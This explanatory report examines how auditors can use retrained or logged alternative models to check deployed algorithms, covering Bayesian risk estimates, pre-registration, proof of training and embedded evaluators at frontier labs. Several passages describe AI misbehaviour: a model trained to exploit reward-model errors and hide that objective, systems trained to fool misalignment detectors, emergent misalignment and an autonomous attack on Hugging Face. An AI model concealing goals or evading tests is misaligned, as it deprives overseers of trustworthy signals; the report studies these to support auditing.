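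States can also have antidiscrimination laws that apply to credit, and the monitor did not assess whether Upstart's variables complied with them. The CFPB's rule interprets a federal statute, so whether a lender has to consider alternatives under state law depends on each state's statute and how its courts read it.

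## Whether a bad alternative counts against the deployed policy

Upstart's monitor searched for an alternative that was better than the deployed model, but a sample of alternatives can also contain worse ones. Suppose an auditor reruns the insurer's training, and 30% of the runs produce a strategy that breaks the ban on price walking. The strategy that the insurer deployed passes the auditor's tests. The argument for trusting it less anyway has three premises:

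1. The sample represents what the insurer's process tends to produce.
2. The deployed strategy came from that process.
3. The auditor's tests sometimes miss a violation.

If all three are true, the deployed policy could be a violator that the tests missed. This is more likely when violators make up a larger share of the sample.

### How much the sample changes the risk

Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect. Let *v* be the violation share and *c* the fraction of violators that the tests catch, and assume that the tests never flag a compliant policy. The chance that a policy which passes is a violator is then

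*v*(1 − *c*) / [*v*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *v*)].

Suppose the tests catch 80% of violators. If 30% of 1,000 policies are violators, 60 violators and all 700 compliant policies pass, so a policy that passes has a 7.9% chance of being a violator. If only 2% are violators, the chance is 0.4%. The deployed policy gets the same test result in both cases, but it is about 19 times more likely to be a violator in the first.

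Better tests make the sample less important. If they catch 99% of violators, the two figures fall to 0.4% and 0.02%. Paired quotes probably catch most price walking, so the sample adds little there, but it adds more for rules that are hard to test, such as a ban on misleading customers.

A small sample also leaves the risk very uncertain. If three of ten reruns produce violators, the 95% confidence interval for the share of violators is about 7% to 65%. The corresponding risk that a passing policy is a violator ranges from 1.4% to 27%.

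### Finding one violator proves little

An auditor who searches a large enough class of policies will almost always find a bad one. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for almost any single decision, a sufficiently flexible class contains a model that performs nearly as well but reverses that decision. If the class contains a bad policy whether or not the insurer's training produces one, finding it by search is no evidence about the deployed policy.

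Rerunning the insurer's own training, by contrast, shows how often it produces violators. Getting three violators in ten runs is about 320 times as likely if 30% of runs produce them as if 2% do. The first premise therefore requires a sample from the insurer's own process, including its choice of which model to deploy.

A single *better* alternative can still matter in a disparate-impact case, however rarely training would produce it.

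### What if the company screened its policies?

If a company tests several policies and deploys one that behaves well, the deployed policy is not a random draw from the training recipe. Such screening can be effective with little loss of task performance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a language model on a narrow task makes it misbehave in unrelated ways. In open models, the misalignment typically appeared only after at least 75% of the task learning, so choosing an earlier checkpoint could avoid most of it. For OpenAI's GPT-4o, a lower learning rate avoided 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance.

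How much screening lowers the risk depends on how the developer uses its tests. The Alignment Forum post *validating against a misalignment detector is very different* describes a developer whose training ideas produce an aligned AI system (one that behaves as intended) only 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned systems and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each system that fails and tries another idea, the first system to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. If the developer instead trains a system to pass the test, and the test is easy to circumvent, the chance probably stays near 10%, because training can remove the signs that the test detects without removing the misalignment.

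Suppose the insurer has an in-house test that catches 80% of violators, and it retrains until a strategy passes. This reduces the risk that the deployed strategy is a violator from 30% to 7.9% before the auditor arrives. If the auditor's tests independently catch 80% of the remaining violators, passing them reduces the risk to 1.7%. But if the auditor only repeats the in-house test, the strategy is certain to pass and the risk stays at 7.9%. If the insurer trained its strategies against that test, the risk could still be close to 30%. The sample therefore remains relevant after screening, but the auditor needs to know how the insurer used its test results to calculate the risk.

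### Judging a company by policies it never used

It also seems unfair to hold a policy against a company that never used it. Courts face a similar problem with evidence about the kind of person a defendant is. Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2026), in *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence*, consider an area where people with a burglary record make up 1% of the population but commit 80% of burglaries. They argue that it would be a mistake to conclude from these figures that a suspect's record multiplies the odds of guilt by 80. The record makes it more likely that the suspect has committed *some* burglary, but the trial is about a particular one, and people with records may commit a different share of burglaries like it. They suggest that this is partly why such evidence is more acceptable in decisions about releasing defendants before trial, where the judge is assessing a general risk.

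A violation share resembles a criminal profile because it describes what a recipe tends to produce. But the deployed strategy came from the recipe, so if the three premises hold, the share applies to it more directly than a profile applies to a particular crime. The company also chose the recipe, whereas people can't choose their ancestry, which was the basis of the statistics in one drug case that Di Bello and colleagues discuss.

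Even an accurate probability may not justify a penalty. In a standard example, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and no evidence shows which one did not take part. Many philosophers think it would be wrong to convict any of them on the 99% figure alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* calls such puzzles a key challenge to using probability theory to model legal proof. But according to *The e-value and the Full Bayesian Significance Test* (2022), the statistician Dennis Lindley argued that collective liability is sometimes the better principle of justice.

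An auditor rarely has to settle that debate. When tests catch 80% of violators, a policy that passes is more likely than not to be a violator only if the violation share exceeds 83%. The auditor can also run more tests on the deployed policy without declaring the company guilty, though this takes the company some time.

### When the violation share becomes a target

If regulators act on violation shares, companies will try to lower them. This is desirable if companies make violations rarer, but they could also lower the shares by making violations harder to detect.

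Suppose the auditor's tests flag 24% of the insurer's reruns one year and 2.4% the next. The insurer may have repaired its profit formula, so that the share of reruns that break the rule fell from 30% to 3%. Or it may have trained its strategies to pass the tests, so that 30% still break the rule but the tests now catch only 8% of those. A deployed strategy that passes has a 0.6% chance of breaking the rule in the first case and a 28% chance in the second.

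The auditor can tell these cases apart by keeping some tests secret. If the insurer really repaired the formula, the secret tests will show the improvement too. Another Alignment Forum post, *when is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues more generally that developers should keep some measures out of training, because those measures determine how well they can measure alignment afterwards.

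### Four uses of the evidence

How much evidence the auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to do with it.

Finding the company liable generally requires evidence about the deployed policy. For price walking, that evidence is paired quotes or customers' bills. A sample of alternatives can't replace it, and the auditor doesn't need a sample if the evidence exists. Disparate impact is a partial exception.

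**Triggering closer testing** requires much less evidence. Suppose a thorough investigation costs £50,000 and would save customers £2 million if it found a violation. The investigation is worthwhile if the chance of a violation is above 2.5%. If earlier tests catch 80% of violators, a policy that has passed them still has a 2.5% chance of being a violator when the violation share is about 11%. Three violators in ten reruns would be a reasonable trigger, even though the estimate is rough, because a mistake would only lead to an unnecessary investigation.

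Repairing the score requires evidence that it favors violations. A high share of violating policies isn't enough, since they could be common for another reason, such as a faulty starting policy. The auditor can compare the scores of violating and compliant policies, and can also change the score to see whether violations become rarer.

Such a comparison needs repeated runs. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) tested whether training misaligned language models to be more consistent made them more or less misaligned. Two methods reduced misalignment in 19 of 20 runs. If increases and decreases were equally likely, a result at least that lopsided would occur about once in 25,000 times. A third method reduced it in 19 of 27 runs, which is lopsided enough to occur by chance only about 5% of the time. Because the researchers made 28 comparisons, they required a probability below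 0.18% to call a result significant. An auditor who checks many rules at once needs a similar correction.

A sample of reruns is best suited to **predicting future retraining**. Suppose that each year the insurer retrains until a strategy passes tests that catch 80% of violators, and that results are independent from year to year. If 30% of reruns produce violators, the chance of deploying at least one violator within five years is about 34%; if 2% do, it is about 2%. These estimates hold only while the recipe, the data and the market stay similar, so the auditor should also try reruns on plausible future data.

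### When a finding survives a model update

A finding about one model can quickly become outdated. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) warns that a platform can change its model for the worse as soon as an audit ends. The model can also change during the review, as happened at Upstart and in a 2020 study of polarization on Facebook that *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) cites.

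Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, try to make findings last longer by auditing a class of models. Their main example is *statistical parity*, measured as the gap between two groups' rates of positive decisions. The company tells the auditor which class its next model will come from, such as random forests. In a *weak* audit, the auditor estimates the current model's gap and finds one model in the new class whose gap is as close to it as possible. In a *strong* audit, the auditor identifies every model in the class with about the same gap, a group called the *prospect class*. If the company's next model belongs to this group, the finding about the gap still applies.

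An earlier approach required an updated model to give the same answers as the old one on all the auditor's test cases. Ajarra and Basu point out that this leaves the company almost no room to change the model. Their approach lets individual decisions change as long as the gap stays the same.

The wider guarantee takes more data. For a weak audit of a finite class, Ajarra and Basu give a sample size on the order of

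(18/ε²) × ln(8*N*/δ),

where *N* is the number of models, ε is the permitted error in the gap and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With ε at five percentage points and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 86,000 cases for 1,000 models and 136,000 for a million. Estimating one model's gap that precisely, with 95% confidence, takes only about 770 cases from each group. The formula is an upper bound, so a real audit might need fewer. But if the class is so flexible that it can fit any pattern of decisions on any number of cases, no finite sample is enough.

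For large classes, Ajarra and Basu sample models and estimate the share that belongs to the prospect class. They tested this on rearrest and student-performance data, with a simple model as the original and neural networks or random forests as the possible updates. With 1,000 labelled cases, their estimate was off by at most half a percentage point.

Unlike the models in a near-optimal set, those in a prospect class share the audited property and may have very different scores. If the audited model has an unlawful gap, every model in its prospect class has about the same gap. A model's gap can also change when the company's customers change, even if the model doesn't.

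A finding about a class of policies lasts longest when the company enforces the property directly. Suppose the insurer's software caps every renewal quote at the price for an equivalent new customer, whatever strategy the optimizer produces. Once an auditor has verified the cap, the finding still holds after any retraining that leaves the cap in place.

### Is an arbitrary choice a wrong in itself?

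A company that picks a near-optimal model by chance may seem to wrong the people whom another such model would have treated better, even if all of the models comply with the rules. Haghighat and colleagues cite the term "crisis of justifiability" for this problem. People disagree about whether the choice actually wrongs anyone.

Kathleen Creel, a philosopher, and Deborah Hellman, a legal scholar, argue that an isolated arbitrary decision usually isn't a serious concern. A lender that uses a poor model mainly harms its own business, and it generally has no duty to applicants to pursue profits efficiently. As *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) explains, they think arbitrariness becomes serious when many institutions use the same kind of model. If one lender's model misjudges an applicant, the applicant can try another lender, but if every lender uses that model, the applicant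 can't get a loan anywhere. One remedy they favor is choosing at random among several good models for each decision, so that no single model's mistakes exclude the same people everywhere.

*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a book chapter by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, takes a stricter view of important decisions, arguing that making them arbitrarily disrespects the people affected and that being able to apply elsewhere may do little to excuse it. Few people would accept a lender that chose borrowers by the color of their sneakers. In the US, governments often have a legal duty to give a rational basis for their decisions, but private companies have no such general duty.

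The sneaker example is more extreme than a choice between two accurate models, because each of those models has some basis for its decisions and only the choice between them lacks a reason. That may still matter in medicine. Lockfisch and colleagues argue that patients can't meaningfully consent to decisions whose rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals* (2024) adds that the choice can harm someone even when all the models make the same prediction. For example, two models might both refuse an applicant a loan but differ in what the applicant would have to change to get one.

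Another position is that organisations able to choose among equally accurate models should use that freedom to reduce discrimination. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* draws on work that argues for this.

Some of the arbitrariness is also avoidable error. Haghighat and colleagues find cases where two good models disagree, use held-out data to see which model does worse on them, and correct that model. After repeated corrections, disagreement was often close to zero and accuracy was competitive. The method doesn't help when all the models make the same mistake.

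The other remedies have drawbacks. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* notes that combining many models makes decisions harder to explain, and that people often dislike random selection. Its own lowest-score rule resolves every disagreement among models in the prisoner's favor, which a lender with limited funds could not do for every applicant.

When people make the final decision, an arbitrary score may not affect it. An auditor could test this by copying the design of *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), a field experiment in college admissions that randomly assigned which of two equally accurate models' scores each reviewer saw. If applicants' chances depend on which score the reviewer sees, they have a stronger claim to a reason for the college's choice of model.

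## The access an auditor would need

Anyone can get a quote from an insurer's website, but only the insurer knows which other strategies it considered and what profit it forecast for each. How much an auditor can learn therefore depends on what the insurer provides. The table lists six kinds of access.

| Access | Questions the auditor can answer | What the auditor still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
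| Queries to the deployed policy | Does it break a rule in the situations tested? | Whether the score rewards violations |
| Model weights | Do the model's inner workings point to a violation that the tests missed? Do slightly altered copies break the rule? | What a fresh training run would produce |
| Search record and saved checkpoints | Which candidates did the company have, and did it have a good reason for its choice? | Whether the search missed a better policy |
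| Score or simulator | Do policies that break the rule score higher? | How often the company's training finds them |
| Data and training code | Does anything in the data or the code encourage violations? | How often training produces them |
| Compute to retrain, with the data, code and score | How often does the training recipe produce violations? Can a search find a compliant or fairer policy that scores about as well? | Whether the results will hold for next year's data |

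An auditor can sometimes work without the most intrusive access. To find out whether price walking raises the insurer's forecast profit, the auditor needs only to run the forecasting software on two price lists that differ in their renewal prices. The insurer can run it instead and return only the results, which keeps its model of customer behaviour secret. The auditor should also submit the deployed strategy, to check that the software returns the forecast in the insurer's records. The forecast is informative even if it is inaccurate, because the optimizer relied on it too.

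An auditor can answer some legal questions with queries alone. NTIA, a US government agency that has studied outside access to AI systems, suggests that inputs and outputs may be enough to examine whether a system has produced unlawfully discriminatory outcomes. They are enough to measure a disparity, which is the first step of the disparate-impact test. The third step requires an alternative model, so Upstart's monitor also needed data to build one.

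### Four teams and a hidden objective

An experiment at Anthropic gives some evidence about how much access matters. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a language model a flaw and asked four teams to find it.

The researchers started with Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it on documents describing 52 invented errors in the reward models that score answers during training. One supposed error was that reward models give higher scores to recipes containing chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish. The researchers then rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of the errors. It also began to exploit the other five, and new ones that it read about while answering a question. This suggested that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it to conceal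 this objective.

The teams knew nothing about the flaw. To succeed, a team had to explain the cause of the odd behaviour and identify more than 90% of the 52 errors. The table shows how many hours each team needed to make the key discovery that the model contained information about the invented errors.

| Team | Access | Hours of work | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | 1.5 | Succeeded |
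| 2 | Weights and training data | 31 | Succeeded |
| 3 | Weights and training data, but not one tool for analysing the model's internal activity | 10 | Succeeded |
| 4 | Queries only | Over 70 | Failed |

The successful teams all found the documents about the errors, which made up 0.01% of the 4.5 million texts in the main dataset they received. Two of the teams used a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that picks out recognizable concepts in a network's internal activity. It led them to a concept that was active in those documents. The researchers later found that an ordinary search for texts similar in meaning to the first team's prompt would have worked as well.

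The third team wasn't allowed to use that tool. It had the weights but only queried the model, so it succeeded by combining queries with training data. It found the documents by searching for an invented name that happened to appear in several places. By then it had also noticed that the model's answers mentioned reward models, and it was about to search for that term.

The fourth team identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Marks and colleagues believe that queries could have been enough in principle, but that the team had too many explanations to consider. For example, it couldn't rule out that somebody had trained the model to produce each odd behaviour separately. With access to the training data, the team could often have ruled this out, because the data contained no examples of some of the behaviours.

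The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of access, because the teams also differed in size and background, and the fourth consisted of researchers from outside Anthropic. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary of the work, calls access to training data crucial in this exercise but advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. It also notes that real training data may not contain a small set of documents that fully explains the problem. In an insurer's data, the clue might be years of records in which prices rose at every renewal. These would be easier to overlook than a memo about exploiting loyal customers, which the data is unlikely to include.

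The exercise supports giving auditors the training data when they need to explain a model's behaviour. It doesn't show how useful alternative policies would be, because the teams examined a single model and received no rejected candidates.

### Who should run the training?

An auditor can get alternative policies in three ways. The auditor can retrain the system independently, the developer can retrain it under the auditor's supervision, or the developer can hand over candidates saved during the original search.

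| | Auditor retrains | Developer retrains under supervision | Developer supplies logged candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Training runs, plus the work of rebuilding the system | Training runs, plus the auditor's time | Small, if the developer kept the candidates |
| Trade secrets | Code and data leave the company | Code and data stay on the company's machines | The auditor sees the candidates and their scores |
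| Personal data | The auditor needs customers' records | The records stay with the company | The auditor can test with invented customers |
| Independence | High | Depends on how closely the auditor supervises | Low, unless the auditor can verify the record |
| Best use | Checking disputed results | Estimating how often the recipe produces violations | Judging the company's choice |

Independent retraining is the hardest form of access to arrange. The auditor needs the exact data, since even a 2% change in the data reversed the model's usual behaviour in the shipping-office experiment. If a model uses customers' addresses and the company deletes them before sharing its records, the auditor will be studying a different recipe. For a frontier model, the training runs would also cost more than any auditor could pay.

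Supervised retraining avoids most of these problems. The company freezes its training recipe, and then the auditor chooses the random seeds. The company runs the training on its own machines, and the auditor evaluates the resulting policies with tests the company hasn't seen. To check that the company followed the recipe, the auditor can watch some runs or repeat a few on separate equipment. Because the company still controls most of the process, this arrangement suits a routine review better than a fraud investigation.

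Logged candidates are usually the cheapest option, and they provide information that retraining can't. A rerun in 2027 may show what the insurer's training recipe tends to produce, but not which strategies its managers were considering when they chose one in 2026. If the log contains a compliant strategy with nearly the same forecast profit as the deployed one, the managers need to explain why they didn't choose it.

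Logged candidates are a poor basis for estimating a violation share because many may be near-copies of one another. The developer may also have deleted some to save storage. An auditor who wants to use the log therefore has to ask the developer to start keeping one before the search begins.

### Making a search record credible

A company has an interest in how its search record looks, so an auditor needs a way to check it. Chou and colleagues find that a company that discloses only its final model can choose selectively among equally good models without being detected. Their recommended remedies include pre-registration and proof of training.

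*Pre-registration* means committing to a plan in advance, as researchers commonly do before a clinical trial. The insurer would file a plan before training begins, stating the data, the score, the tolerance, how many strategies it will train and how it will choose among them. The auditor could later check whether the deployed strategy is the one the plan would have selected.

The number of attempts matters because some models pass a test by luck. Suppose an unfair model has a 5% chance of passing a fairness test. If a company tries 50 such models and the results are independent, there is a 92% chance that at least one passes. An auditor who sees only that model may conclude that it is fair, but knowing about the other 49 would give the auditor a reason to test it again on new data.

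The insurer can commit to a plan without revealing it by filing the plan's *cryptographic hash* with the regulator before training. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. Even a small change to the file gives a different code, and creating a second file with the same code is impractical. The insurer shows the auditor the plan afterwards, and if it gives the same code, the insurer hasn't changed it. After the insurer files the hash, the parties can take the random seeds from a public source of random numbers so that no one can choose favourable ones.

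Development rarely goes exactly to plan because engineers find bugs and data arrives late, so a workable system would let the company file dated amendments that give reasons. An amendment filed before the results are known is much less suspicious than one filed afterwards.

*Proof of training* provides evidence about whether the company followed the plan it pre-registered. In one simple form, the company saves a checkpoint at regular intervals, along with a record of the data used in between, and files a hash of each. The auditor picks some intervals at random, restarts training from the checkpoint at the beginning of each, and checks that the result matches the next checkpoint. The auditor has to allow for small discrepancies, because different hardware can produce slightly different results.

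Checking a random sample of intervals takes far less compute than repeating the whole run. Suppose the run has 1,000 intervals and the company has misreported 100 of them. Checking 29 at random takes about 3% of the original compute and gives a 95% chance of including at least one misreported interval. If the company has misreported only one interval, the chance of including it is about 3%.

The auditor has to see the data and the checkpoints to do this. A *zero-knowledge proof* could in principle remove that need by letting a company prove that it carried out a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. But producing the proof takes much more computation than the calculation itself, so it is more practical for a small pricing model than for a large language model.

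As Chou and colleagues note, proof of training certifies only that the recorded training could have produced the model. It also doesn't show that the record is complete, since a company could prove that 20 runs took place without mentioning another 80. The auditor can look for missing runs by comparing the record with the company's computing bills and the logs of the machines it used. This ordinary accounting work may do more than any cryptography to establish that the record is complete.

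### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Outside evaluators of frontier AI have usually had much less access. In June 2026, the nonprofit METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by sending it queries. OpenAI let METR see the model's unedited reasoning and answered a questionnaire, but its communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post about the results.

Some evaluators have also tested unfinished versions of models. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints since GPT-4. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the final launch candidates.

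Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint isn't enough, because some problems arise earlier. Its example is an attack that OpenAI's autonomous systems made on the AI company Hugging Face long before the final checkpoint. Apollo, a research group that tests whether AI systems covertly work against their developers, also argues that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures as on the model.

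Anthropic and OpenAI have both recently let evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR. Anthropic said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. The evaluators can examine that information and publish their conclusions. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six-member team uses Anthropic's offices, equipment and internal tools.

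Anthropic can require redactions, which limits what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and to say which conclusions depended on redacted evidence.

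For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR read a private version of the report and extensive unpublished data. This access didn't stop METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers can't fully check that judgement, so they have to rely on METR's independence and competence.

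OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has its own assignment. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for several of them:

- Apollo will assess, among other things, the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. It will receive selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, and the compute it needs for its tests. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six of its staff will work within OpenAI for four months.
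- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It will be able to sample checkpoints from the run and read transcripts of what the model did during training.
- Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

The fourth organisation, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Its staff will spend six weeks reviewing how well OpenAI's internal tests detect problems such as deception and reward hacking. They will see many transcripts from past training and evaluation runs. OpenAI will cover compute costs but won't pay Transluce for the work. OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. Transluce can ask for more access and will report which requests OpenAI refused.

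Transluce says that this isn't comparable to the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Researchers made the same criticism in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). One complained that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such assessments exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

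For an audit of alternatives, the checkpoints and training transcripts are the most useful part of these arrangements. An evaluator can use them to see when a behaviour first appeared in a run and whether it earned reward. But they come from runs the developer has already carried out. None of the arrangements appears to include a full set of rejected candidates or funding to repeat the training, and the compute OpenAI provides is for testing.

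It is also unclear how much influence the evaluators would have. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings barely affect the developer's decisions. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessment, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. Continuous assessment would suit a study of alternative policies because the evaluators could ask the developer to save candidates during the search.

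### What regulators can demand

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to admit evaluators and set many of the terms. Regulators can sometimes insist on access. The EU's AI Act treats some uses of AI as high-risk, including credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance. Once the high-risk rules apply to a system, Article 74 entitles national authorities to its documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their work requires. The authorities can obtain the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and other checks have proved insufficient.

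The documentation must explain the main design choices and what the system optimizes, which helps an authority ask whether the score rewards violations. But the Act doesn't expressly require a company to keep its rejected candidates or pay for new training runs. An authority with the data and code could retrain a small model at its own expense. Home and motor insurance are not on the high-risk list, so these powers wouldn't cover an insurer like the one in the example even if it operated in the EU.

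Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Under Article 92, the European Commission can evaluate such a model to check compliance when the company's documents are insufficient, or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts and request access to the model through queries or other technical means, including source code. This article doesn't mention rejected candidates or retraining either.

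Section 166 of the UK's Financial Services and Markets Act may be more useful for the insurer. It lets the FCA require a firm to provide a report by an outside expert, known as a skilled person, and the firm normally pays. The FCA could ask the expert to examine rejected strategies or supervise new training runs, although the firm might object to the cost.

Banking comes closest to having an established practice of comparing models with alternatives. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk, which shaped US bank practice for over a decade, treated comparing a model with alternative theories and approaches as fundamental to sound modelling. It also recommended comparing a model's outputs with those of other models. The guidance focused mainly on whether models were accurate and banks used them properly. It left the choice of alternatives largely to the bank, and it didn't recommend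 or fund a random sample of near-optimal models.

One commenter in NTIA's consultation suggested modeling access to AI companies on the New York Federal Reserve, which embeds a team in every major bank in New York. Such a team can follow a decision while the bank is making it, so it depends less on the records the bank chooses to keep.

### Two access packages for the insurer

A minimal package for the insurer would require no new training, and no customer records would leave the company. It would contain:

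- as many test quotes from the deployed strategy as the auditor wants, for customers the auditor invents
- a profit forecast for any price list the auditor submits
- the search record, including the saved candidates, their forecasts, their test results and the reasons for the final choice
- the hash of a search plan filed before training
- the right to publish what the insurer refused to provide or asked the auditor to redact.

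If the insurer deployed the loyalty strategy, with a forecast profit of £10.02 million, the auditor would detect price walking from the test quotes. The forecasts would show whether raising renewal prices increases the score, and the search record would show that the insurer had an even-margin strategy with a forecast profit only 0.2% lower. The auditor couldn't tell how likely next year's training is to produce another price-walking strategy.

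To estimate that, the auditor also needs the model's weights, the training code and the customer data, all in a secure room at the insurer's offices. The auditor also needs interviews with the people who chose the strategy, and enough compute to repeat the insurer's entire process 59 times under supervision. It takes 59 clean results to support a violation share below 5%.

If the insurer normally trains 20 strategies and deploys the one with the highest forecast, repeating that process 59 times takes 1,180 training runs. At ten minutes a run on one machine, that would take about eight days. A company that expects to make £10 million a year from the result can afford that much computing. If each run took a day, the insurer would need 100 machines for 12 days, and the auditor might settle for fewer repetitions and a less precise estimate.

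The package should also cover runs on other plausible data, such as records from a year when more customers switched insurers. If the insurer then changes its profit formula, the auditor could repeat the runs with the same seeds to see whether the change makes violations rarer.
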